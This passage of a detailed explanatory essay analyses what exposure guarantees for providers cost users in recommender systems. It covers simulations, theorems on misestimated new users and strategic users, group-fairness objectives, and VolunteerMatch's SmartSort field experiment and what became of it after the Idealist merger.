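The full guarantee for MovieLens ensures no exposure when each user has one slot, but it controls nearly nine-tenths of all recommendations when each user has ten. Much of the apparent effect of list length on this dataset could come from the guarantee starting to take effect.

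The Amazon data avoid this problem but have another. With one slot per user, the highest floor is a single showing, and a fixed list can't give a provider a fraction of a showing, so any floor above zero means one full showing. The curve can therefore drop only between no guarantee and the weakest one. The same is true of the simulated market, with 1,000 users and 1,000 producers. A small drop there would still show that the platform can pair every user with a different producer while losing almost no matches.

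With lotteries, by contrast, the guarantee is already meaningful at one slot, because each of the 1,680 films could get 0.56 expected showings from the 943 users. Honig and colleagues therefore probably started with a real loss of matches at one slot, which could then shrink, whereas in the film data Seputis and colleagues started with a loss that could only grow.

The loss of 15 to 25% with ten slots remains the better guide for a platform with long lists that wants to know what complete equality would do to the average user. But few platforms would want complete equality. In the smaller Amazon test that Seputis and colleagues used to compare rounding methods, the floor was at half its maximum, and average utility was 0.95 with ten slots and 0.94 with 25. These figures appear to be relative to the best list each user could have had, since a score relative to the single best item would be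 well above 1. If so, a floor at half its maximum reduced the average user's utility by only 5 or 6%, and the longer list made little difference.

Seputis and colleagues also say the earlier result depends on having far more users than producers. Having many users per producer does help, because the platform can search more people for each producer's fans. But the arXiv test had only 2.5 authors per paper, and the theorem concerns the diversity of users' preferences rather than the number of users. If a million users all loved the same song, showing any of them a different one would still be a loss.

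### Simulated gains in sales

So far, each match has counted equally. Seputis and colleagues also simulated sales and found that exposure floors between about 30% and 60% of the maximum could increase them.

In the simulation, each user looks at a list of recommended products and buys each one with a probability equal to its relevance score. Each product can sell only once, so showing the same product to many users wastes recommendations. Stricter exposure floors spread users over more products, and the share of products that sold often rose.

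This is the same effect as in the earlier example of charities that each need one volunteer. It should hold for second-hand goods, where a seller typically has one of each item. (One of the study's researchers works at Vinted, a marketplace for used clothes.) We can infer little from it about songs, or about shops with full warehouses. Even for single items, some of the gain may come from the comparison, because a live marketplace replaces sold products with the next-best ones, which already spreads traffic without any floor.

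The second simulated outcome was the total value of sales. Here the platform also had to reach a given fraction of the highest value it could achieve. Moderate requirements raised sales value, while very strict ones made the lists so irrelevant that users bought less.

The gain in value depends on an assumption, which Seputis and colleagues state openly, that each producer's value is inversely proportional to its popularity. The least popular producers are therefore worth the most per sale, so almost any rule that moves traffic towards them will increase the value of sales. In the six-user example, suppose a match with A is worth 1, a match with B 2 and a match with C 3.14, in inverse proportion to their total match probabilities. A floor of one showing raises the total value by 41%, from 4.4 to 6.2, although the number of matches falls by 4.5%. If all matches were worth the same, the value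 would also fall by 4.5%.

A platform with real prices doesn't need to assume that niche products earn a higher margin, though some do. It can multiply each match probability by the actual margin and set the program to maximise profit. If unpopular providers are worth more per sale, they will get more traffic even without a fairness constraint.

### Exposure that users cannot use

The program predicts how many matches an exposure guarantee will lose, and this prediction can be badly wrong if the match probabilities leave out something that stops users from acting. For example, when a system recommends places to visit, a user may love the idea of a small museum but have no way to get there before it closes.

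*Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the price of fairness then has no upper limit. Its example has one popular place that every user can reach and one lesser-known place that no user can reach. The recommender doesn't account for travel, so it predicts a match score of 1 for the popular place and just under 1 for the other. Suppose a share τ of all recommendations must go to the lesser-known place. The program predicts almost no loss, but the users sent there can't visit, so visits fall by τ.

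The price is "unbounded" because Zhang and colleagues define it as the best total divided by the fair total. This ratio is 1 / (1 − τ), which grows without limit as τ approaches 1. Measured as the share of matches lost, the price is τ and can't exceed 100%. When τ is 0.2, the ratio is 1.25 and the loss is 20%. This is consistent with the earlier limit for exposure floors, under which a platform can't lose a larger share of its matches than the share of recommendations it redirects. The example shows that the loss can be that large even when the predicted loss is close to zero.

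The proof also uses a stricter rule than Zhang and colleagues' original one, which gives each lesser-known place at least a fraction τ of the average exposure of the popular ones. Under the original rule, with one place of each kind, the lesser-known place would get at most half of the recommendations, so the loss of matches could never exceed 50%. Their conclusion still holds under that rule if there are many places that nobody can reach. With 99 of them and τ equal to 1, the one reachable place would get only 1% of the recommendations.

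Real cities are less extreme because most places are within reach of somebody. The program still makes a milder form of the same error when it shows a restaurant to users across town who would never travel there and counts this as exposure. The restaurant meets its exposure floor but gets no customers. A guarantee that counts actual visits would avoid this problem, but the platform would need data on who went where.

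A linear program can account for limits on travel if the platform knows them. It can set the match probability to zero for every user who can't reach a place and exclude those users from the place's exposure total. Only users who can get there then count toward the exposure floor, so the program gives a realistic estimate of the matches lost to the guarantee. If too few users can reach a place to meet its floor, the program has no solution, and the platform at least learns that it can't keep the guarantee.

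When places also have limited room, such as a museum with a fixed number of tickets, the problem can still be solved exactly if each user gets one recommendation and takes up one unit of capacity. It is then a network flow problem, and ordinary linear programming finds a whole-number solution. Zhang and colleagues argue that limited room makes the problem too hard to solve exactly, but their proof uses this same case, where the claim is mistaken. The problem would become hard if users took up different amounts of capacity, for example because they arrive in groups of different sizes.

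Their own method, SPACE, changes the training data instead of the allocation. It trains an existing recommender on real users plus invented ones who could plausibly reach the lesser-known places, in numbers that reflect each place's capacity. In tests on three datasets, SPACE gave lesser-known places substantially more exposure without reducing accuracy, which often improved. If the original recommender had scored these places too low, as recommenders tend to do with items they rarely show, better estimates would help both users and providers.

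## Which users bear the cost

When the average loss is small, a few users can still lose a lot. In the six-user example, a floor of 2 reduces total expected matches by 16%. u1 and u2 lose nothing, but u5 loses a third of their expected matches and u6 loses half.

The linear program moves the users with the smallest gaps between their match probabilities. A user's gap can be small because they like several providers about equally, in which case they lose little, or because they rarely respond to anything. Suppose one user has a match probability of 0.6 with A and 0.2 with B, and another has 0.06 and 0.02. Switching to B would lose 0.4 matches for the first user and 0.04 for the second, so the program moves the second, although either would lose two-thirds of their matches. Dividing each user's scores by their best score removes this bias, but it doesn't help when a user's scores are nearly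 equal only because the platform knows little about them.

### New users look easy to move

A platform has almost no data on someone who has just signed up. Greenwood and colleagues assume that it gives new users the average scores of existing users, which is a sensible forecast. But when some people love an item and others dislike it, their scores average to a middling one, so new users seem to have weak preferences.

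Suppose a platform has 100 users with one recommendation slot each. Forty are known fans of provider P, forty are known fans of Q, and twenty are new. Half of the new users would turn out to be fans of P and half fans of Q. Nobody much likes a third provider, M.

| Users | P | M | Q | Loss if moved from favourite to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fans of P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 40 fans of Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
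| 20 new users (estimates) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With a floor of 20 showings per provider, the program minimizes the total loss of matches by showing M to all 20 new users and nobody else. Expected matches fall from 82 to 76, or 7%, but the new users bear the whole loss and get 60% fewer matches. The forecast is correct, since a new user does lose 0.3 matches on average.

This can also keep the platform from learning what new users like. Fans of P and fans of Q respond to M equally often, so showing M to a new user reveals nothing about their taste, while showing them P once would be quite informative.

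### The misestimation theorem

Greenwood and colleagues prove that this harm can be almost total, even when the program is designed to protect the worst-off user. Their price of misestimation compares the worst-off user's true score under the flawed estimates with the score that user would get if the platform knew everyone's tastes. Scores are again relative to each user's favourite item.

The theorem covers n items and two equal groups of known users with exactly opposite tastes, each group making up more than 1/n of the population. The remaining users are new, have the same mix of tastes, and get average scores. Without an exposure guarantee, the program has a solution in which the price of misestimation is at most one half. With the full guarantee, it can be arbitrarily close to 100%, depending on the match probabilities.

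The table above fits these conditions. Without a guarantee, the platform can show each new user P or Q with equal probability, which gives them 56% of their best possible score on average. They would get 100% if the platform knew their tastes, so their score is 44% lower than it could be. Under the full guarantee, the program always shows new users M, which gives them 22% of their best score. If the platform knew their tastes, all users would share the recommendations of M and get 63%, so new users' scores are 65% lower than they could be. Lowering the two smaller match probabilities to 0.02 and 0.01 changes these losses to 49% without the guarantee and 96% with it.

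The general proof works the same way. It shows that new users never see either of the two items that some group likes best, so they get at most the value of a second choice, which can be arbitrarily small.

The limit of one half depends on the coin toss. The estimates rate P and Q equally, so showing P to every new user would be an equally good solution to the program. New users who prefer Q would then get only 11% of their best score, which is less than M gives them. How harmful a guarantee looks therefore depends partly on how well the platform would otherwise have treated its new users.

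### The test with unknown authors

On arXiv papers, Greenwood and colleagues did not find the increase in loss from misestimation that the theorem allows. In each run, they treated a random 10% of the 500 authors as unknown and gave them the average scores of the other 90%. They then compared the worst-off author's true score with what correct estimates would have produced. The loss was already high without a guarantee, and adding one barely lowered the unknown authors' scores further. With correct estimates, the worst-off author started with a high score and lost a lot near the full guarantee, so the gap narrowed.

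This is partly because all 50 unknown authors had identical estimates, so without a guarantee the best plan was to show them all the paper with the highest average score. In the theorem, a popular item suits half of the new users. Computer science has far more than two kinds of reader, so the paper with the broadest appeal is probably a poor match for at least one of the 50 authors.

Two other measures gave less reassuring results in smaller tests with 40 authors and 20 papers. Greenwood and colleagues measured the loss within the unknown group, replacing the lowest score with either the sum of the logarithms of all scores or the sum of the three lowest. Under both measures, misestimation did more damage near the strictest guarantee.

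A 2025 reproduction by Honig and colleagues upheld the main finding, that misestimated users don't lose more from item fairness. This is little reassurance for a platform that serves newcomers well, for example by asking about their interests at sign-up, because its new users have more to lose than authors who were already getting nearly irrelevant papers.

### Rigid and flexible tastes

Some systems deliberately give provider fairness more weight in recommendations to people with varied tastes. One such algorithm, PFAR, is discussed in *Who Pays?* (Farastu, Mattei and Burke, 2022), a short position paper without experiments. This approach lowers the total loss, because people with varied tastes are more open to the providers the platform wants to help. But users with rigid tastes bear less of the loss, and a user might gain by appearing rigid.

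Let u be what a user gets from an ordinary recommender, δ the user's loss when the platform adds provider fairness, and u_a what the user would get by faking a narrow profile that exempts them. Faking pays if

u − u_a < δ

The loss from misleading the recommender must be smaller than the loss it avoids. Farastu and colleagues call this ε-bossiness. In allocation theory, a rule is "bossy" if someone can change what others get by misreporting their preferences, without changing what they get themselves. The ε is the small sacrifice that a bossy user accepts here.

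In the six-user example with a floor of 2, u5 sees B and loses 0.2. If u5 ignores B often enough for the estimate to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, the program shows A to u5 and B to u2, who loses 0.3. Farastu and colleagues assume that the total loss is fixed, so other users lose exactly what the bossy user avoids losing. In the linear program the others lose more than that, because the original plan already had the smallest possible total loss. Here the true total loss rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

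Providers can also be harmed, as Farastu and colleagues point out. If the platform puts a weight of 0.55 on the lowest exposure instead of fixing a floor, u5's pretence makes full equality appear to sacrifice too many matches. The program then gives a floor of only 1, and B and C lose a showing each.

To do this, u5 would have to know that the platform guarantees exposure, that B benefits from it, and that ignoring B shifts the burden. With one slot u5 loses nothing by pretending, but with ten slots they would also lose recommendations of B that they would have enjoyed. According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), strategic behaviour by users is likely to be "relatively limited", though there may be an exception when users believe that the system is promoting content regardless of their interests. An exposure floor could easily give them that impression.

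People try to steer recommenders. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 750 people using a custom music player. Everyone heard random songs from the same pool, but the instructions differed. People who believed the algorithm mainly watched likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who believed it mainly watched listening time. Those who expected to get personalised recommendations afterwards gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't.

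In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants reported similar behaviour on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

Cen and colleagues found that many users adapt to what they think the algorithm does, but did not test whether anyone feigns narrow tastes to escape a provider guarantee. Most of the behaviour they describe helps the system learn what a user wants. Some of it would backfire under PFAR, because people who hide their favourites to avoid being "pigeonholed" may look more flexible than they are and so be given more of the burden. The larger effect is probably unintentional, with people who only ever play three artists avoiding the burden and those who explore more widely carrying it.

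### Limiting any one user's loss

A platform can make every user contribute by requiring a minimum number of disadvantaged providers in each list. However, Farastu and colleagues warn that users may learn to skip a slot that always holds something less relevant. In the example with new users, showing M to everyone a fifth of the time would also raise the total loss from 6 matches to 12.4.

Alternatively, the platform can limit how much any user loses. Let b_i be the expected matches from user i's best possible list. A floor on each user's utility is then another linear constraint:

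Σ_j w_ij x_ij ≥ θ b_i for every user i

where θ is the share that each user is sure to keep. A second option is to penalise the largest regret, meaning the largest gap between a user's best list and what that user gets. Mladenov and colleagues do this with one extra variable, R:

Maximise Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij − λR, subject to

R ≥ b_i − Σ_j w_ij x_ij for every user i

with the other constraints as before. This is the same trick that put the lowest exposure into the objective. In the six-user example with a provider floor of 2, the losses are:

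| User | No protection | Each user keeps at least two-thirds | Regret penalty, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| u3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| u4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| u5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| u6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Both methods help u6 but make other users worse off, and the total loss rises. The penalty even makes u5 worse off, because it counts the matches a user loses and ignores how many the user started with. A user floor avoids that, but it can conflict with the provider floors and leave the program with no solution. Neither method stops a bossy user, though each limits the burden on other users.

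Mladenov and colleagues measure a user's regret against a very demanding standard, namely what the user would get if the platform kept all of their favourite providers going, whatever this did to everyone else. In simulations with several recommendations per user, the largest regret was 60% of average welfare when all the recommendations counted equally, and 40% when the later ones counted for very little. Some of the best-off users got less under the paper's plan than if every user had been shown their own favourites, so the burden doesn't always fall on people who were already badly served. In that model, it falls on those with a good substitute nearby, and people with popular tastes often have one.

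### Protecting groups of users

Limits on individual losses don't prevent the platform from treating one kind of user worse than another. Seputis and colleagues therefore minimise the conditional value at risk, a measure of how bad the worst cases are on average, over groups of users. The loss of group g, which has N_g members, is the average share of their best list that they lose:

L_g = (1/N_g) Σ_{i in g} (1 − Σ_j w_ij x_ij / b_i)

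With G groups, the objective is:

Minimise τ + 1 / ((1 − α) G) · Σ_g max(L_g − τ, 0)

The program chooses τ along with the allocation. The result is the average loss among the worst-off fraction 1 − α of groups. At α = 0 this is the average over all groups, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the loss of the single worst-off group.

Suppose there are four groups and α = 0.5, so the worst half counts. Two plans produce these losses:

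| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 9% | 15% |
| Second | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

For the first plan, the formula with τ = 10% gives 10% + (20% − 10%) / (0.5 × 4) = 15%, the average of the two largest losses. No other τ gives a lower figure. The first plan has the lower average loss, but the second has the lower conditional value at risk. To keep the problem linear, the program replaces each max(L_g − τ, 0) with a variable s_g that must be at least L_g − τ and at least zero.

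Seputis and colleagues compared this objective, conditional value at risk, with two others: average utility and the utility of the worst-off individual. They grouped MovieLens users by genre and Amazon users by product category, and built ten groups into their simulated market. Under the other two objectives, disadvantaged groups got 20 to 40% lower relevance than advantaged ones. Conditional value at risk consistently reduced the differences between groups and, by their account, did no meaningful harm to the rest. They give no comparable percentage in their conclusion for the gap that remained.

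Part of the original gap may not come from exposure floors. If each user's scores are divided by the score of their best item, a user with ten items scoring 0.8 gets a total of 10 from their ideal list, while a user with one item at 0.8 and nine at 0.4 gets 5.5. No objective can improve on an ideal list, so optimizing conditional value at risk can narrow only the part of the gap caused by the floors or a poor allocation.

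Protecting the worst-off individual can leave gaps between groups because the objective depends only on that person's loss. Suppose the provider floors force one user with very unusual tastes to lose half of their best list. Under this objective, every plan in which nobody else loses more than half is equally good, even if one group loses 40% and another loses nothing. Protecting groups by their average loss can miss severe individual losses. A group of 100 has an average loss of 2% if two members lose everything and the rest lose nothing. A platform can use both kinds of protection, since both are linear.

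The choice of groups matters for users as it does for providers. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), which reproduced an earlier method for narrowing gaps between user groups, found that how researchers group users strongly affects whether the algorithm looks fair. Seputis and colleagues used only one grouping per dataset.

None of these protections works for new users, because the program calculates their losses from the same flat estimates. In the earlier example, it would calculate that a new user who sees M keeps 40% of their best score, when the true figure is 22%. One remedy is to add a linear constraint that limits new users' share of each provider's showings to their share of the audience. In the example, at most four of M's 20 showings could then go to new users, and the other 16 would have to go to fans of P and Q.

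## A field test at VolunteerMatch

Most estimates of how many matches an exposure guarantee loses come from simulations or logged data. VolunteerMatch, the site that connects volunteers with charities, ran a live test of a ranking that spreads out sign-ups.

Manshadi, Rodilitz and colleagues (2022), in *Online Algorithms for Matching Platforms with Multi-Channel Traffic*, sampled 100 online openings on VolunteerMatch that had each asked for five volunteers. Some got far more than five and others far fewer. In hindsight, 49% of the sign-ups from people browsing the site could have gone to openings that were still short of five.

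The same four researchers, Vahideh Manshadi, Scott Rodilitz, Daniela Saban and Akshaya Suresh, designed the new ranking. VolunteerMatch wanted more openings to get at least one sign-up each week without losing sign-ups overall.

### Counting the first sign-ups in full

The team's objective gives each opening j a threshold d_j. Every sign-up up to the threshold counts as 1, and every later one counts as γ, a number between 0 and 1. (This γ is unrelated to earlier uses of the letter.) With Z_j for the number of sign-ups, the objective is:

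Maximise Σ_j [ min(Z_j, d_j) + γ · max(0, Z_j − d_j) ]

An opening with a threshold of 5 and 50 sign-ups contributes 5 + 45γ to the objective. At γ = 1 this is the total number of sign-ups, and at γ = 0 the extra 45 add nothing. If every threshold is 1, the objective equals γ times total sign-ups plus (1 − γ) times the number of openings with at least one sign-up, which is a weighted mix of VolunteerMatch's two goals.

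If the platform knew every visitor in advance, and expected sign-ups were certain, this would be a linear program. It needs one extra variable per opening, s_j, for the sign-ups that count in full:

Maximise γ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij x_ij + (1 − γ) Σ_j s_j, subject to

s_j ≤ Σ_i w_ij x_ij for every opening j

s_j ≤ d_j for every opening j

with the slot and probability lines as before. There is no exposure floor, so an opening that nobody wants gets no showings. The program spreads traffic only because the fiftieth sign-up for a small job is worth less than the first sign-up for another.

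### The limit on any algorithm

VolunteerMatch doesn't know who will visit next or what they will be willing to do. The team measured an algorithm by its competitive ratio, the share of the total achievable with perfect foresight that the algorithm is guaranteed to reach even if visitors arrive in the worst possible order.

Suppose two charities need one volunteer each. The first visitor would accept either, and the second will accept only one of them, but the platform can't tell which. If it knew, it would send the first visitor to the other charity and fill both places. Because it has to guess, half the time the second sign-up goes to a charity that already has a volunteer, where it adds γ instead of 1. The expected value is 1.5 + 0.5γ out of a possible 2.

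The general proof in *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* extends this to many charities with large thresholds. Each batch of visitors is willing to help one charity fewer than the batch before, and the platform doesn't know which charity will drop out next. It can do no better than share the visitors equally among the charities still in play. By the time about 63% of visitors have come, all the remaining charities have reached their thresholds, and the other 37% of sign-ups count only γ each. So no algorithm can guarantee more than this fraction of the best total:

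(e − 1 + γ) / e

That is about 0.63 at γ = 0, 0.82 at γ = 0.5 and 1 at γ = 1. The proof assumes an arrival order close to the worst possible, so these values are a poor forecast of results in an ordinary week.

### A penalty that grows with each sign-up

A simple rule reaches this limit when thresholds are large. It multiplies each opening's appeal, a measure of how likely the visitor is to sign up for it, by a penalty value that depends on x, the share of the threshold already filled:

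ψ(x) = 1 − (1 − γ) · exp(−1 + min(x, 1))

The platform then sorts by the product, highest first. The penalty plays a similar role to a dual price, but it multiplies the score instead of adding to it.

In this example, three openings, A, B and C, have appeals of 10, 9 and 7 for every visitor. Each has a threshold of two, and γ = 0.5. The penalty value is 0.82 for an empty opening, 0.70 for a half-full one and 0.50 for a full one. Each sign-up is assumed to go to whichever opening is ranked first. Visitors who leave without signing up don't change the scores, so the table omits them.

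| Sign-up | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Goes to | Total for A/B/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | **8.16** | 7.34 | 5.71 | A | 1/0/0 |
| 2nd | 6.97 | **7.34** | 5.71 | B | 1/1/0 |
| 3rd | **6.97** | 6.27 | 5.71 | A | 2/1/0 |
| 4th | 5.00 | **6.27** | 5.71 | B | 2/2/0 |
| 5th | 5.00 | 4.50 | **5.71** | C | 2/2/1 |
| 6th | **5.00** | 4.50 | 4.88 | A | 3/2/1 |

Sorting by appeal alone would have sent all six to A, for a value of 4. The rule gets 5.5.

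The sixth sign-up looks like a mistake because C still has a free place. A sign-up there would count in full, and C's appeal of 7 is more than the 5 that A is worth at half credit. The rule discounts C anyway because it is half full, which saves its last place for a later visitor who might accept only C. This makes sense if such a visitor may come, but here all visitors are the same and the place stays empty. At γ = 0, a full opening scores zero, and the six sign-ups fill all six places.

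The guarantee also weakens when thresholds are small. The team's formula multiplies it by e^(−1/d), where d is the smallest threshold. This factor is 0.90 when d is ten sign-ups but 0.37 when d is one, the threshold that VolunteerMatch's goal implies.

The best ranking maximises the sum of penalty values times sign-up probabilities. Finding it is harder than sorting because each opening competes with the others on the list. Sorting loses little if most visitors leave without signing up. In the team's model of how volunteers choose, if at most 10% of visitors sign up for anything, sorting keeps at least 90% of the best value. Errors in the appeal estimates weaken this guarantee. If true appeal can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25 times the estimate, the guarantee is multiplied by 0.64.

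### SmartSort

The version that went live, SmartSort, has one penalty for every opening and a short memory. Its score is:

appeal × (1 − exp(−1 + min(Z/12, 1))) / (1 − 1/e)

Here Z is the number of sign-ups in the past seven days. The penalty is the theoretical one with γ = 0 and a threshold of 12, rescaled so that an opening with no recent sign-ups keeps its full appeal. Appeal goes up to 10 and depends on how close the opening is and how recently the charity posted it, the same two factors that determined the old ranking.

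The formula doesn't account for how many volunteers a charity needs, so a park clean-up looking for 50 people moves down the list as fast as a tutoring job looking for one. That seems a real weakness, though one sign-up only lowers a score of 10 to about 9.5. With the appeals of 10, 9 and 7 from the example, nine people would sign up for A or B before C reached the top.

Real scores are much closer together. The team compared two Dallas zip codes to choose the strength of the penalty. Each results page shows 25 openings, and the 25th-best had an average appeal of 9.81 in the city centre and 9.33 on the outskirts. In the centre, a single sign-up therefore pushes a top opening off the first page, and its replacement scores about 9.9 and is probably within a mile of the visitor. On the outskirts, a top opening with one sign-up drops a few places but stays on the page. If the formula had divided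 sign-ups by 5 instead of 12, one sign-up would have cut the score to 8.7, and the replacement on the outskirts could have been six miles away.

The team also simulated a market modelled on Dallas, with 300 openings and 3,000 volunteers. Penalties up to the chosen strength substantially raised the number of openings with a sign-up and reduced total sign-ups by less than 1%. When the appeal scores were off by up to 50% in either direction, the loss was still under 5%.

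A stronger penalty usually reduces sign-ups, but it can increase them. In one small example from the appendix, a stronger penalty sends the second of three volunteers to an empty opening, which leaves the more popular one available for the third. Expected sign-ups rise from 2.11 to 2.17.

VolunteerMatch's ranking cannot redirect volunteers who arrive through outside links, such as a charity's Facebook post. These links accounted for 30% of sign-ups by volunteers in New York between August 2020 and March 2021. To account for this traffic, Manshadi and colleagues propose the Adaptive Capacity algorithm. If a charity needs ten volunteers and five arrive through its own links, the usual rule treats it as half full and moves it down the ranking, whereas Adaptive Capacity treats it as an empty opening with five places. In tests on problems built from VolunteerMatch data, Adaptive Capacity produced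 fewer surplus sign-ups than a stand-in for the site's existing practice.

### Two regions and their neighbours

The team switched whole regions to the new ranking and compared each with a similar region that kept the old one. If they had given the new ranking to half of a city's visitors, the results would have been hard to interpret, because both halves would have been signing up for the same openings.

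SmartSort launched in Dallas–Fort Worth on 24 May 2022, with Houston as the comparison. The data cover the ten weeks before and the ten weeks after. SmartSort then launched in three Southern California areas in random order: western Los Angeles in November 2022, eastern Los Angeles in December and San Diego in January 2023. The team treated these areas as one region because they share borders. They compared the last ten weeks before the first launch with the first ten weeks after the last one, using San Francisco and San Jose as the comparison.

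| Region | Weekly sign-ups, before and after | Change | Openings with a sign-up each week, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth (SmartSort) | 262 → 309 | +18.0% | 183 → 222 | +21.5% |
| Houston | 151 → 180 | +19.0% | 118 → 133 | +12.3% |
| Southern California (SmartSort) | 1,259 → 1,504 | +19.5% | 851 → 1,035 | +21.6% |
| San Francisco and San Jose | 545 → 656 | +20.4% | 359 → 404 | +12.7% |

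Sign-ups rose seasonally in every region, in the summer in Texas and around the new year in California. A difference-in-differences estimate removes the seasonal effect by subtracting the comparison region's change from the treated region's. This subtraction gives a rise in coverage (the number of openings with at least one sign-up) of 9.2% in Dallas and 8.9% in Southern California, and a fall in total sign-ups of about 1% in both. The paper's main estimate, from regressions on the weekly data, is an 8% rise in coverage.

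The method works only if the two regions would have followed parallel trends without SmartSort. The evidence for Texas is mixed. In the ten weeks before the switch, Dallas's coverage was already growing about two percentage points a week faster than Houston's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). If that gap had continued, it alone would have produced a bigger gain than the team found. However, Dallas's sign-ups were also growing faster by about the same amount, which probably explains most of the gap in coverage, and the team's preferred regressions hold the number of sign-ups constant. A week-by-week comparison also showed no steady drift. A second pair of regions, in another state and season, gave almost the same result, which is more reassuring.

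### How certain the gain and the loss are

Each experiment has only 40 data points, one per region per week. With sign-ups held constant, the estimated rise in coverage is about 9% in both experiments, and the standard errors imply a range of roughly 4% to 14%. Without that adjustment, the estimates hardly change, but the ranges widen to −10% to +31% in Dallas and −3% to +20% in California, so neither estimate is statistically significant.

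The adjustment is reasonable because coverage closely follows total sign-ups, and SmartSort had no visible effect on the total. But it only measures how many openings get at least one sign-up for a given total. The test therefore gives good evidence that SmartSort spread sign-ups more widely, but much weaker evidence that it left the total unchanged. In California, the estimated change in sign-ups is −1%, with a range from about −13% to +12%. A true loss of 10% would fit these data and, judging by how closely coverage follows sign-ups, would cancel nearly all of the gain in coverage. Nothing suggests a loss that large, and the team's simulations point to a much smaller one, but a test of this size could not detect a loss of 1% to 5%.

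The California analysis also leaves out the top 1% of openings by sign-ups in each region, so a few extreme cases don't dominate the results. SmartSort pushes these openings down the most. If some of their lost sign-ups went to other openings, the remaining data would include the gain but not the loss, making the total look a little better than it was.

*Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* projects that, if the effect were the same nationwide, 30,000 more sign-ups a year would go to openings that would otherwise have had none. In Southern California alone, a 9% rise means about 75 more openings get a sign-up each week, or nearly 4,000 over a year.

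### Which openings gained

Most of the gain came from openings that went from no sign-ups to exactly one. Relative to the comparison regions, the number of openings with exactly one sign-up rose by 13.6% in Dallas and 16.7% in California, while the number with three or more fell by about 36% in both. SmartSort therefore shifted sign-ups mainly away from the most crowded openings, which could best spare them. In Dallas, however, the separate estimates for these two groups were too noisy to be statistically significant.

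Another measure is the share of sign-ups that went to openings that had received none in the previous seven days. In Dallas this share barely changed, from 55.7% to 55.4%, while Houston's fell from 66.3% to 58.9%. The estimated improvement of 7.6 percentage points comes from Houston's decline, so it depends more than usual on Houston being a good guide to what Dallas would have done without SmartSort. The California result is easier to believe because the share rose from 50.8% to 53.8% with SmartSort and fell in the comparison region.

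Dense areas seemed to gain more. In the parts of Dallas–Fort Worth with more than 3,000 people per square mile, coverage rose by 12.9% and sign-ups by 1.1% relative to similar parts of Houston. Elsewhere, coverage rose by 4.1% and sign-ups fell by 4.1%. This fits the zip-code comparison, since city centres have more good substitutes than suburbs. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and many people sign up across the boundary between the two kinds of area.

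All of these figures count openings, not organisations, so a large charity with 20 listings could account for 20 newly covered openings. The experiments didn't measure whether SmartSort helped small charities, or those run by or for marginalised groups. It would help them if their openings were the ones going unnoticed, which is plausible but untested. Also, people who sign up may not turn up to volunteer.

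### Display or popularity

VolunteerMatch worried that moving popular openings down would reduce sign-ups. In a 2024 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Saban explained that the team had no data to show whether the crowded openings were more popular or just more visible. If they had been more popular, she said, total sign-ups should have fallen. She concluded, with "many, many caveats", that the crowding was mostly an effect of display.

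If so, the openings were close substitutes, so spreading traffic among them would lose few matches. Close substitution is plausible for openings sorted by distance and date, but less so for songs, films and books, since people often want a particular one.

The field test is good evidence for platforms whose providers have limited capacity, such as those for jobs, rentals or appointments, but weaker evidence for others. On a music service, for example, the same penalty would take plays away from popular artists without relieving them of excess demand, because any number of people can play a song.

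### After the merger

VolunteerMatch made SmartSort its default ranking and, according to Saban's 2024 account, launched it nationwide. In January 2025, VolunteerMatch merged with Idealist, which lists jobs and volunteer roles at nonprofits. The two sites became one platform on 8 September 2025, and VolunteerMatch's old web address now leads there.

SmartSort may no longer be in use after the move to Idealist. Idealist's search guide describes a default order called Best Match, which puts the listings closest to the visitor's search criteria first, and an alternative that puts the newest first. It mentions no penalty for sign-ups, though a help page might not cover every part of a ranking. Another feature has nearly the opposite effect to such a penalty. According to Idealist's *Do you have any tips for how I can improve my volunteer listing?*, organisations can "renew" a listing to send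 it back to the top of the results, every 7 days with an annual membership and every 45 days without one, so charities that pay can do this about six times as often.

### Other attempts to help small nonprofits

Live tests on commercial platforms, such as Kwai's test of support for new videos, mostly measured how creators responded. Two projects with nonprofits are more similar to the VolunteerMatch test.

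Manshadi and Saban, with Soonbong Lee of Yale, also redesigned how Feeding America, a network of food banks, distributes unplanned food donations. Stanford reports that the old system offered each donation to one agency at a time, gave it 90 minutes to answer, and stopped after four refusals. Nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste. Smaller agencies often missed out because nobody was free to check the offers, and the system favoured agencies likely to accept. The new design sends each offer to several agencies at once, gives them 45 minutes to answer, and uses a ranking to choose among those that accept. The published gains, substantially less waste and a more equal distribution, come from a simulator. Feeding America adopted some of the changes, including the shorter wait.

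The other project ran on a live site and promoted providers because they were underfunded. The behavioural science nonprofit ideas42 worked with Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. In one of two pilots over the 2023 and 2024 giving seasons, visitors in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi saw pop-ups suggesting local nonprofits with little funding. The recommended nonprofits had 43% more unique visitors and 18% more profile views, and total donations to them through the site rose by 253%.

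Those gains are large but hard to interpret. ideas42 gives no sample size and describes no control group, and donations usually rise in the giving season anyway. It also reports 165% more donations and a 65% larger average gift, which together would mean a total rise of about 340%, not 253%. The pilot probably did bring attention to charities that few donors would otherwise have found, but it has no equivalent of VolunteerMatch's count of total sign-ups to help show whether the money was new or would have gone to other charities.
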